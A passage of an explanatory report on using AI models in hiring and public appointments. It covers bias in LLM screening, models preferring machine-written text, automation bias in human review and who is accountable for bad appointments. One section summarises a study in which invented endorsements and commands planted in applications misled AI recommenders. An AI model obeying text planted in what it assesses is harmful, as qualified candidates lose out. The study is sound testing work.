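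The average gap also understates how often a name changes the model's answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two candidates in a pair different answers in 3,643 cases, or 15% of the total. The researchers used a setting intended to make the model give the same answer to the same text, so the name should account for nearly all of these differences. Most of them went in opposite directions and cancelled out across pairs, leaving an average gap of 3 points, but that does little to help a candidate who was rejected.

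A name is only one cue to a candidate's sex or race. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into twelve versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. All twelve had the same work history, education and skills. They differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and adjectives that people tend to apply to men or women, such as "technical" and "understanding". Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for each version. On average, every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

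In a smaller test, Keita and colleagues separated the adjectives and similar descriptions from the name, title and pronouns. The descriptions raised salary estimates for men in all eight combinations of model and assigned role, while the name, title and pronouns did so in only four. Removing names, as the Judicial Appointments Commission and the British government's Succession Select do, would therefore have removed only part of the difference. Most of these models are old, and a salary estimate is not a shortlisting decision. Still, the gap favoured men, whereas most of the later models in the interview test favoured women, so an employer can't assume that a model that passes one bias test will pass another.

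### Weights that nobody chose

Researchers can estimate how much weight a model gives to each criterion by changing one detail of a profile at a time. Hoffmann and colleagues did this for a European freelance marketplace that used Gemini 2.0 Flash. They invented 10,800 profiles, one for every combination of attribute values, and tested them against 16 project briefs, each for a software developer with at least five years' experience at €400 a day. The model rated each freelancer's chance of being hired on a ten-point scale.

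The model scored candidates 2.25 points lower for too little experience, 1.2 points lower for having no track record on the platform, and 0.7 points lower for a distant set of technical skills. A simple weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. In effect, the model was using a points system much like those in older automated tools, except that nobody had written or approved it.

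Most of these weights look sensible, but one is odd. The model took off between 0.3 and 0.6 points when a freelancer's rate differed from €400, even if it was lower. One of its explanations was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience". Yet each profile stated the years of experience, and the researchers had varied rate and experience independently, so a low rate did not indicate less experience in this set. Some clients might still distrust a low price and others would welcome it, but the model lowered the score for all of them.

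On average, a female or Arabic-sounding name made almost no difference to the score, but the weight the model gave to other characteristics varied slightly between groups. Charging too little lowered women's scores more than men's, while inexperience lowered the scores of men with Arabic-sounding names by about 0.07 points less than those of men with European names. Such differences could decide only a near tie, and an audit that compares group averages would miss them. When the model ranked candidates side by side instead of scoring them one at a time, skills and demographic characteristics both counted for more. An organisation that uses its model for rankings therefore can't rely on tests of its scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model tested, is now old, and researchers would have to measure its successors' weights separately.

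### Text written by a model, or for one

If applicants write with the same software that employers use to assess them, style may count for more than substance. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written before chatbots became common and had models write a new opening summary for each, based on the rest of the résumé. They then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human one. After adjusting for writing quality, they found that the larger models had a self-preference of 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o's was 82 points, which means it would pick its own summary about 91 times in 100 when the two were equally good. Models also chose their own summaries where human readers had judged the original better.

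"Self-preference" may not be quite the right name, because GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own more often than not. Part of the effect may be a general preference for machine-written prose. In simulated shortlisting for 24 occupations, candidates who wrote their applications with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. If an institution restricted applicants' use of AI, as the Judicial Appointments Commission does, and then screened them with such a model, it would put those who followed its rules at a disadvantage.

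Simple measures reduced the preference. Telling the model to ignore who or what had written the text lowered it from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o. A majority vote with two much smaller models lowered GPT-4o's preference to 30. All these models date from 2024. Privacy International's results with ChatGPT CVs also suggest this preference, but they too come from GPT-4-generation software, at least on Talenteria, and matching keywords could explain them. Neither study shows how strong the effect is in a current model.

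Models can also be misled when applicants add text that isn't reliable evidence of their ability. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, gave models small groups of candidates in which one met all three criteria (education, experience and skills) and the others met two. They then added material to one of the weaker applications, such as irrelevant remarks, an invented endorsement from a senior figure or a command addressed to the software. With the invented endorsement, Gemini 3 Pro's share of correct choices fell from 83.5% to 41.5%, and GPT-4o's fell from 82% to 73.5%. Irrelevant remarks lowered the accuracy of all four large models by 9 to 29 percentage points. Commands lowered the accuracy of three of them but raised Gemini 3 Pro's.

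Before the researchers added any text, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 91% across the recruitment tests, so only the largest changes mean much. The added text had little effect when the best candidate was clearly ahead. When rivals fell short on two criteria instead of one, GPT-4o chose correctly about 98% of the time whatever the researchers inserted. A warning in the instructions reduced the loss caused by a false endorsement from 8.5 points to 2.

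A false endorsement might also fool a human reader, but a panel member can call the supposed referee. Someone who reads the application will probably notice a command addressed to a machine. These are among the few errors that a reviewer can catch from one file, provided they read it instead of relying on the score.

### Are human assessors any better?

A model should be compared with the people who would otherwise do the work, because they also discriminate and disagree. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. Talenteria rightly points out that qualified reviewers may weigh the same CV differently.

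Bronkhorst and Becker (2026), in *Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection*, make one of the stronger cases for software. Their tool scores what candidates write in simulated business problems, which is richer evidence than a CV. Its makers applied topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to 33 million words from 15,411 applicants for leadership posts. Psychologists interpreted the groups as 38 competencies, such as strategic thinking, and experts labelled examples to train the software to recognise them. Dolan (2026), in *Can an algorithm judge a future leader?*, explains that the tool is not a language model of the kind that writes text.

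Across three further samples, the tool's scores correlated with those of human assessors at 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the first sample, of 1,168 applicants, the human scores came from three assessors with more than 30 years' experience each. The tool's scores also correlated at 0.51 to 0.54 with the outcomes Bronkhorst and Becker used to check them. According to Dolan, these outcomes concerned career progression. Correlations of that size explain a little over a quarter of the differences between people in those outcomes, which is useful to an employer but leaves most of the differences unexplained.

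Bronkhorst and Becker conclude that the tool "seems to be on par with the human rater", citing accuracy and recall of 0.91. But these figures measure how well the software reproduces experts' labels, so they cannot show that it judges leaders as well as the experts do. The tool also used more of the scale than human assessors, who tend to bunch their scores. A wider spread makes candidates easier to separate, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because random scores would also cover the whole scale. Bronkhorst works for an assessment firm, which is a reason to have the study repeated independently.

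*Automatic scoring*, an earlier study, tested machine scoring of short exercises in dealing with other people. It also did not use the kind of language model that now screens CVs. It found that machine scores could replace one or more human assessors without weakening the link to later outcomes, which suggests that software can most safely take over this kind of scoring.

*Automatic scoring of speeded interpersonal assessment center exercises via machine learning* (2023) also reports that the machine's scores were closer to the human assessors' scores when the assessors agreed with one another. When they disagreed, a difference between the software's score and an assessor's does not show which was wrong.

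The best argument for a model may be that an employer can test it. Gao and colleagues tested each of their models on 48,048 matched profiles. No selection panel could assess that many, and its members would behave differently if they knew about the test. An employer who finds a fault in a model can change the instruction and repeat the test, as Xu and colleagues did. But the results apply only to the version tested, and Talenteria says it releases a new version of its product about once a month.

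## Do experts catch the model's mistakes?

A panel that receives recommendations from software may accept a bad one despite evidence against it in the file, which psychologists call automation bias. It may also distrust the software so much that it rejects good advice, which they call algorithm aversion. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of biased advice in hiring, quotes a standard definition that divides automation bias into omission and commission errors. A recruiter makes an omission error by missing a problem that the software failed to flag, such as an expired licence, and a commission error by rejecting a good applicant because the software gave them a low score.

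Most researchers study this with invented candidates, as they do when testing the models themselves. They plant errors or biases in the advice and count how often people accept them.

### Following a biased recommendation

For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 528 people in the United States through an online panel to screen CVs for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of them were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the group to which the researchers had assigned the participant. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. The researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose that person, so every remaining choice included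 two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

In the first round, participants saw no recommendations and favoured White candidates 49% of the time for high-status jobs and 41% for low-status ones. In later rounds, they saw recommendations that the researchers had written but presented as the work of AI. When these included only the two White candidates for a high-status job, participants favoured White candidates 90% of the time. When they included only the non-White candidates, participants favoured those candidates 91% of the time. For low-status jobs, both figures were about 85%. Wilson and colleagues also tested a milder bias, copied from the behaviour of three real language models. For high-status jobs, these recommendations favoured White candidates 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time.

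The four candidates were about equally good, so a participant who followed the advice lost nothing in any one round and may have used it to break a tie. The 90% figure therefore does not mean that people will accept nine in ten of a model's mistakes. People would probably resist more if the software backed someone clearly worse, but the experiment did not test that. It does show that human review can leave a bias almost undiminished when candidates are close, which is also when models are weakest. Inattention does not adequately explain the result, because the researchers had already removed the 15% of rounds in which somebody chose the unqualified candidate.

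Participants' opinions of the advice did not reliably predict how much it influenced them. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for a high-status job when the advice backed only non-White ones. This is consistent with Surati and colleagues' interviews, in which recruiters felt in control of choices that software had largely shaped. Most of Wilson's participants had little or no experience of hiring, which is a limitation of the study, although those with more experience did no better.

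### Professionals who overrule the software

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023, half from human resources and half from banking, for an experiment described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The human resources staff chose whom to "hire" from 12 pairs of real people, who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, and were paid more if the people they chose had done more sums. The bankers chose whom to lend to and were paid more if those people had repaid more money.

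About a third of the professionals decided alone, and the rest saw grades from an automated tool, which was a random forest rather than a language model. One version of the tool ignored gender and nationality, while the other strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers warned those who received the second version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals largely ignored the tool's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference summary that the professionals followed it in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Choosing between two applicants at random would produce 50% agreement. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the tool. That comparison may overstate the tool's accuracy, since the researchers did not test it on a separate group of applicants, but they reasonably describe the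 result as algorithm aversion.

Even so, the biased tool changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone had slightly favoured women, while those who saw the biased grades discriminated against women and, to some extent, against Italians. The version without gender and nationality removed the gap between men and women but left the preference for Germans. The professionals often overruled the tool, but this did not protect the applicants, because they tended to do so when it disagreed with their own preferences, and a small shift in one direction across thousands of choices was enough to reverse the gender gap. They also had a financial reason to accept some of the bias, because gender and nationality had helped the tool predict who would perform well.

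The set-up probably explains much of the difference between 90% and 55%. Wilson's participants read whole CVs under time pressure, whereas the European professionals compared two short lists of characteristics and had just stated which characteristics they preferred. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, mention another experiment in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. An organisation can't assume that its own staff will tend either to follow or to reject AI recommendations.

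### Recruiters and officials at work

Kaya and Bogers also studied recruiters doing their ordinary jobs. In 2023 Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company where Kaya works, introduced software that compares a vacancy with the CVs in its database and lists the 100 closest matches. The model matches text and writes no opinions. Recruiters can use or skip the list, and can always search the database themselves. They do not see names, photographs or genders. The researchers followed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

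The fairness measure was the share of women in the database who reached a given stage divided by the share of men, so 1 would be parity. When recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.71 for the software's top matches and 0.79 for the people recruiters contacted from the list. It was 0.88 for the people they then found in their own searches, which brought the overall ratio for those contacted to 0.85. When recruiters skipped the list, the ratio for the people they contacted was 0.81.

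Review reduced the software's skew modestly, and the recruiters' further searching reduced it more. One likely reason is that these recruiters could always add someone the software had missed, rather than being asked to approve or reject a verdict. They typically contacted 21 people per vacancy and looked at about four times as many CVs. But recruiters chose when to use the list, often according to how hard the vacancy seemed, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed. The ratio also doesn't account for who was qualified, and Jobindex doesn't know who was eventually hired. The study is good evidence that recruiters can depart from a list, but it provides little evidence on whether they do so in the right cases.

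Officials who have only a button to confirm or change an assessment seem to behave differently. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, an automated tool that prison officials in Catalonia use to assess whether inmates will reoffend. The officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, yet only 18% of the inmates it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. The tool is not necessarily wrong about the other 82%, because a cautious prison service might still want to label them high risk. But the software does not show officials the 18% figure, and if they knew it and examined each inmate, they would probably disagree with the tool more often.

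As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments with a real selection panel. The nearest evidence is an old flight-simulator study, cited in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), in which crews were just as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Panel members who all see the same score before they meet may have the same problem, even though, unlike lone recruiters, they can challenge one another.

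### When the software gathers evidence and people judge it

In the largest field experiment in this area, the software had a different role, which was to interview applicants. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment firm and randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real posts to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters then evaluated the interview and made the hiring decision, also considering a standardised test.

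Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive an offer, and those hired were no less productive. The abstract of the August 2025 version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), reports 18% more job starts and 17% more people still in post after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. Jabarian and Henkel's transcripts suggest that the AI did better because its interviews were more consistent across applicants but still responded to what each person said, and recruiters ended up with more information relevant to the job.

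The voice agent gave no verdict for recruiters to override, so the experiment cannot show whether they catch a model's mistakes. It is better evidence for having software collect the material and people assess it. However, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters spent about twice as long reviewing an AI interview as one that a person had conducted.

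Evidence can easily become a recommendation. *Better Together (2025)* describes experiments in which some recruiters received a report from an AI interview as well as the résumé and its score. These recruiters chose candidates who had weaker résumé scores but whose skills the AI rated more highly. The report clearly influenced their choices, and it may well have contained information that the résumé lacked. But since the same software supplied the measure of skill, the result could also mean that recruiters adopted the AI's assessment. The comparison is even harder to interpret because only about a quarter of invited applicants completed the 30 to 40 minute interview.

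### When review adds more errors than it removes

Reviewers can catch many of a model's mistakes and still make the final result worse. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. Reviewers correct 30% of the wrong ones, which leaves 70 errors, but they also overturn 5% of the 900 correct ones, which adds 45. The total is now 115 errors, compared with 100 for the model alone.

Suppose the model's error rate is *e*, and reviewers correct a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturn a share *w* of its correct recommendations. The final error rate is then *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*, so review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. If the model is right nine times in ten, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to overturn a correct one. In the example they are only six times as likely. They would break even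 if they corrected 45% of the errors, or if they overturned only 3.3% of the correct recommendations.

The same reviewers have very different effects on models of different quality:

| Model's errors per 1,000 | Errors left after review | Errors that reviewers add | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 49 | 6.3% |
| 100 | 70 | 45 | 11.5% |
| 200 | 140 | 40 | 18.0% |
| 300 | 210 | 35 | 24.5% |

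These reviewers reduce errors overall when the model is wrong in more than one case in seven, and add to them when it is wrong less often. If the supplier improves the model, the reviewers could therefore start introducing more errors than they correct, even if they work exactly as before.

The table gives every mistake equal weight, but mistakes are rarely equally serious. A public body may care more about rejecting an outstanding candidate than about interviewing a weak one, so reviewers who save 30 good applicants from rejection might be worth having even if they add 45 needless interviews. The table is also based on the assumption that reviewers behave the same way however good the model is, and there is evidence that they do not.

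Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI of varying quality. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, explains that the recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability, using data from an international test of adult skills, so each answer could be checked against a real score. According to Big Think, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the advice blindly and made worse judgements than those with the poorer AI, who stayed alert and improved with practice. Recruiters who follow a tool blindly should do exactly as well as the tool, so those with the poorer AI must have added enough judgement of their own to outperform the better AI.

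Dell'Acqua's explanation is that checking takes effort and turns up fewer mistakes as the tool gets better. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every fiftieth file has less reason to keep looking than one who finds a mistake in every third. This matters more as models improve, because the remaining errors are rare and hard to spot.

Older research on job tests found the opposite problem. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), studied 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test for low-skilled service jobs but still let managers hire whomever they liked. Managers who more often chose lower-scoring applicants over higher-scoring ones hired workers who left sooner. They presumably believed they had seen something the test had missed, and on average they were wrong. The firms did not assign managers at random, and such a test is far simpler than a language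 model, but the finding is consistent with the example above, in which 45 of the reviewers' 75 changes are mistakes. Those 75 overrides would be poor evidence of careful oversight.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is a statistical summary of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were largest in tasks that involved choosing between options, as selecting a candidate does. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, but adding people tended to lower performance when the AI was better. An employer can therefore truthfully report that a model has improved its panel's decisions even if the model would have done better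 without the panel.

Removing the reviewers is not an obvious answer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviewed 40 works on recruitment software, and none established that a system could safely make the final employment decision. An error rate such as 10% is also hard to measure outside an experiment, so an organisation seldom knows which row of the table applies to it.

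A more promising option is to review fewer files, if there is a way to identify the ones that most need review. Suppose reviewers see only 100 of the 1,000 recommendations, and half of these are wrong. At the same rates as before, they correct 15 errors and add two or three, and the final error rate falls to about 8.8%. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring (2026)* proposes choosing the files by estimating how much bias affected each decision. In its calculations, the 5% of decisions with the largest estimates contained 55% of the candidates harmed by the bias, compared with 6% in a random selection. No reviewers took part, so the paper does not show whether people would correct the flagged decisions. Flags can also cause automation bias if reviewers come to assume that every file without one is sound.

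### Judging before seeing the recommendation

An organisation can also try to change how people review, most simply by making them commit to a judgement before they see the advice. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 members of the public in Spain, who judged the likely guilt of three defendants from witness statements. A fictitious AI system also assessed the defendants, and was right about the first two and wrong about the third. Half the participants saw its assessment before giving their own judgement and half saw it afterwards. The wrong assessment reduced accuracy more when participants saw it first.

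Part of that result follows from the design, because advice can't influence a judgement already recorded. It matters more whether people keep their own view after seeing that the software disagrees, and two earlier experiments that Agudo and colleagues describe suggest that many do. In one, people estimated whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial, and they were most accurate when they made their own estimate, saw the algorithm's and then answered again. In the other, about the ingredients of meals, people who answered before seeing the advice were less likely to accept it when it was wrong, although some still did.

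None of these experiments concerned appointments, but the method is easy to transfer. If panel members are going to read 40 shortlisted files anyway, the software can hide each score until the member has entered a grade, which adds almost no time.

### Warnings, training and the duty to justify

Kupfer and colleagues tested two other methods with 93 people, nine in ten of them students, who used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two management jobs. The researchers planted three errors in the dashboard for each job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the Austrian degree title "Magister". Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

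One group received basic instructions. Another also learned that such systems make errors and that they should check all relevant information. A third learned that data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. The warning about errors led people to check more, but the reminder of responsibility did not, even though the group that received it reported feeling more responsible than the others.

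This is an awkward result for organisations that rely on telling officials that the decision is theirs. It may not hold in every setting, because Kupfer and colleagues also cite a flight-simulator experiment in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. An official who expects a hearing before a tribunal also has much more to lose than a student who expects a few questions from a researcher. The warning was also more practical than the reminder that people would be to blame for mistakes, because it gave them a reason to think the dashboard might be wrong.

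Seeing the model make mistakes may help experts more than a written warning. In several process-control studies that Kupfer and colleagues summarise, people who had seen the software fail during training relied on it less afterwards. In a flight simulator, people who had been taught about automation bias and encouraged to check did better than people who had only been prompted to check. An employer could train a panel in the same way, using a few applications that the model has scored wrongly.

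Training about prejudice has weaker support. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, before they screened CVs. Choices against racial stereotypes then rose by about 13%. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies might include such tests in their training, but none of the direct comparisons behind the 13% figure was statistically significant, so the rise may be due to chance.

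### Explanations and time

Many suppliers offer explanations as the remedy for blind trust. Explanations were not enough in the European experiment, where professionals could see on the screen that the tool gave marks for being male, yet it still shifted their choices against women. The experiment can't show whether explanations helped at all, because everyone who received a recommendation also saw how much each characteristic had contributed to it. Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear benefit from explanations across the experiments they reviewed. Wilson and colleagues cite work in which explanations reduced overreliance, mainly on difficult tasks, and other work in which the effect depended on the type of explanation.

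An explanation probably helps when reviewers can check it faster than they can redo the assessment. If the explanation is "no nursing registration", the reviewer can look at one line of the CV and see at once whether the software missed it. An explanation like "limited strategic vision" gives the reviewer nothing to look up, and may only make the score more convincing. Kupfer and colleagues recommend showing separate ratings for education, abilities and personality instead of one overall match score, which at least gives a reviewer somewhere to start.

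Time also matters, though the evidence is indirect. In Kupfer's experiment, people who opened more of the detailed pages and spent longer on them chose more of the right applicants (correlations of 0.28 to 0.49), but careful people may both read more and choose better. At Jobindex, the candidates who received the most attention from recruiters were also the group most balanced by gender. Neither study varied the time available, and Wilson's did not either, so they do not show how many minutes a file needs. Wilson and colleagues allowed only four minutes for five CVs, but they chose that limit to match the pace of real screening.

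An organisation can test its own reviewers as these experiments did, by putting invented applications with known scoring errors into the queue. Suppose reviewers correct 6 of 20 planted errors and wrongly overturn 2 of 40 sound scores. These rates match the 30% and 5% in the earlier example, but with so few files the true rates could be anywhere from about 12% to 54% for errors caught, and from about 1% to 17% for sound scores overturned. An employer would need several hundred planted files to learn whether its reviewers were helping, which is feasible for a large recruiter but not for a panel that fills two posts a year.

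## Who should answer for an appointment that goes wrong?

Suppose a city appoints a chief bridge engineer whose licence expired two years ago. The expiry date is on the CV, but a model's summary describes the candidate as "fully licensed". The official who signed the appointment had 40 files to approve that week, at six minutes each, and relied on the summary. The head of personnel had bought the software and set that pace. A month earlier, the supplier had released a new version that sometimes misread dates, without testing for this error.

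The official, the city and the supplier could each have prevented the mistake, and each can blame the other two. One view is that the official is fully responsible, because the official signed. Others put the responsibility on the city, which chose the tool and the workload, or on the supplier, at least for faults that nobody else could have found. Responsibility can also be divided according to what each party could know and control. These views concern accountability and blame, not legal liability.

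### The person who signs

Holding the signatory responsible is simple, and it gives a rejected candidate or an angry public someone to question. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, recommend such a rule to government policymakers. They say that a specific person should be answerable for each decision a model contributes to, and that this person cannot pass the responsibility to the model. The rule also gives officials a reason to refuse a workload they cannot handle properly.

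But a signature alone is a weak basis for blame. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't blame me* that philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. The person must have caused or contributed to the harm, and must have understood enough to know how to prevent it. The city's official meets the first condition but only partly meets the second, because opening the CV would have revealed the problem but nothing in the summary gave the official a reason to open it. Fourie and colleagues also set conditions, writing that accountability becomes possible only where people can do the work without the model and check its output against the original sources, which is hard to do in six minutes.

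Faas and colleagues tested how such limits affect people's own sense of responsibility. In their study, 274 people watched videos of a delivery drone in ten critical situations and chose an action each time. A simulated AI system left some participants all six possible actions and others only four, two or one. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever they chose. Participants with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than the rest, while those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The people who felt less responsible did not hold the system's developer more responsible instead.

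An official who can only approve or reject one suggested candidate is in a similar position to the participants with a single option. Those participants could also reject the option but rarely did, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. The participants were novices with nothing at stake, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not how responsible they were. Still, it suggests that an official can sign off every appointment without feeling the responsibility that signing is supposed to bring. The single-option group also made the best decisions, because the simulated AI always left the correct action available. An organisation may therefore have to choose between getting better results and having someone who feels responsible for them.

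People's judgements of an official also depend on the advice the official received. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged decision-makers who had been advised to act selfishly or generously. When a decision-maker followed advice from an AI rather than a person, participants held the adviser slightly less responsible, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the decision-maker slightly more responsible. Participants also punished selfish behaviour more leniently after selfish advice than after no advice, whether the adviser was an AI or a person. An official who says "the model recommended it" may therefore be treated more leniently, even if people hold the official slightly more responsible than if a colleague had given the same advice.

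Separating the duty to explain a decision from blame for it resolves much of the disagreement over signatories. The city's official is the obvious person to ask first. If the official answers, "I had six minutes, and the summary listed her as licensed", the next questions are for whoever allowed only six minutes. By answering, the official has been accountable in Bovens's sense, but does not deserve most of the blame.

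### The problem of many hands

Questioning people further up the hierarchy does not always identify someone who is clearly at fault. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say which of them is responsible for any one result. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, where designers, programmers, managers and sellers all contribute to one system. She added that people often blame the computer itself or treat software faults as inevitable, which makes it even easier for everyone involved to avoid answering for failures. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites her work in warning that responsibility for AI agents may be spread so widely that it loses its force.

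A selection panel can have this problem without any software. Suppose a post requires both technical knowledge and leadership, and three panel members assess one candidate:

| Panel member | Technical knowledge? | Leadership? | Would appoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose one member of a three-person panel thinks a candidate meets both requirements for a job, and the other two each think the candidate fails a different one. If the panel votes on each requirement separately, the candidate passes both by two votes to one and gets the job, but a single vote on the candidate would go two to one against. If the candidate then does the job badly, two members can truthfully say that they thought the person unsuitable. Software that adds up the panel's marks for each requirement would make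 the appointment without anyone noticing the disagreement.

Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a proof by Braham and van Hees about procedures of this kind. If someone is always responsible for the result, and responsibility is never fragmented (roughly, divided so that different people are responsible for different parts of the result), then a single person must determine the outcome. Public bodies use panels to prevent any one person from deciding alone, so they have to accept some risk that nobody is responsible or some sharing of responsibility.

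Thompson's own reply was to judge each official individually, asking what they had contributed and whether they had an excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. He rejected the ideas that the person at the top answers for everything and that the whole group is equally to blame. His approach works in the case of the bridge engineer, where three people each made an identifiable choice. It works less well if nobody recorded who wrote the instruction to the model or who decided that six minutes was enough.

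### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias made a more radical argument in 2004. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises it, a manufacturer normally answers for errors in its products because it controls how they behave. The maker of a machine that learns no longer has that control and cannot predict what the machine will do, so holding the maker responsible would be unfair. Users cannot predict it either, so society must either ban such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for what the machines do.

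*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a wide range of replies. Some philosophers, whom it calls deflationists, think existing institutions can handle any remaining uncertainty. Tigard proposes a forward-looking kind of responsibility, concerned with putting things right. Goetze argues that people can take vicarious responsibility for a system they are closely involved with, as a parent might pay for a window their child broke. Danaher identifies a narrower gap, in which people want to punish someone for harm caused by a machine, but nobody deserves the punishment.

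Matthias's argument seems weaker for appointments than for machines that act alone, because somebody chose to ask a model for the recommendation and a person approves it. An employer can also be responsible for using the tool without being able to predict each output. If tests show that 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the employer knows roughly how many errors to expect, though not which ones, and has decided to accept them or to pay for checking. Researchers found even odd weights that nobody chose, such as Gemini's penalty for freelancers who charged too little, once they tested for them. In most such cases, the apparent gap in responsibility is a failure to test. The gap is harder to dismiss when competent testing misses a rare fault. The proposals of Tigard and Goetze are then more useful than a search for someone to blame, because the organisation can correct the decision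 and compensate the candidate even if nobody was careless.

### The organisation that chose the tool

People looking for someone to blame often choose whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because a human operator can absorb blame and protect the larger system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies her idea to several disasters, including the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so only the pilots were left to blame. An official who approves a model's bad recommendation could be blamed in the same way, because a model that returns a score in the right format has, on paper, worked correctly.

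Elish's idea does not excuse every operator, since some are careless and some have considerable power. Her description fits a junior recruiter who must clear 200 files a day well, but it usually doesn't fit a minister or chief executive who makes an appointment, because they can ask for more time, ask to see the file or stop the use of the tool.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that official policy helps to create crumple zones. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word precisely. Green's first objection is that people cannot reliably do what these policies require, though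 the experiments with recruiters give mixed results on this. His second is that the policies make bad tools look safe. Instead of having to defend a flawed algorithm, an agency can point to the person checking it, and blame that person if something goes wrong.

In Green's clearest example, Detroit police arrested a man because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" work and disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but considers the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to use such a system. He also describes a milder case, in which Austria's public employment service praised an algorithm for its objectivity and precision,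 then called it a "second opinion" when criticised. Organisations that use models in appointments can likewise cite the software's accuracy to justify buying it, then point to the panel's final say when the software is criticised.

He proposes that agencies justify a tool before they use it. An agency would have to write a report showing that the algorithm suits the decision, and test whether people can oversee it, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. If the tool later caused harm, people would ask both why the agency adopted it and whether the operator was careful.

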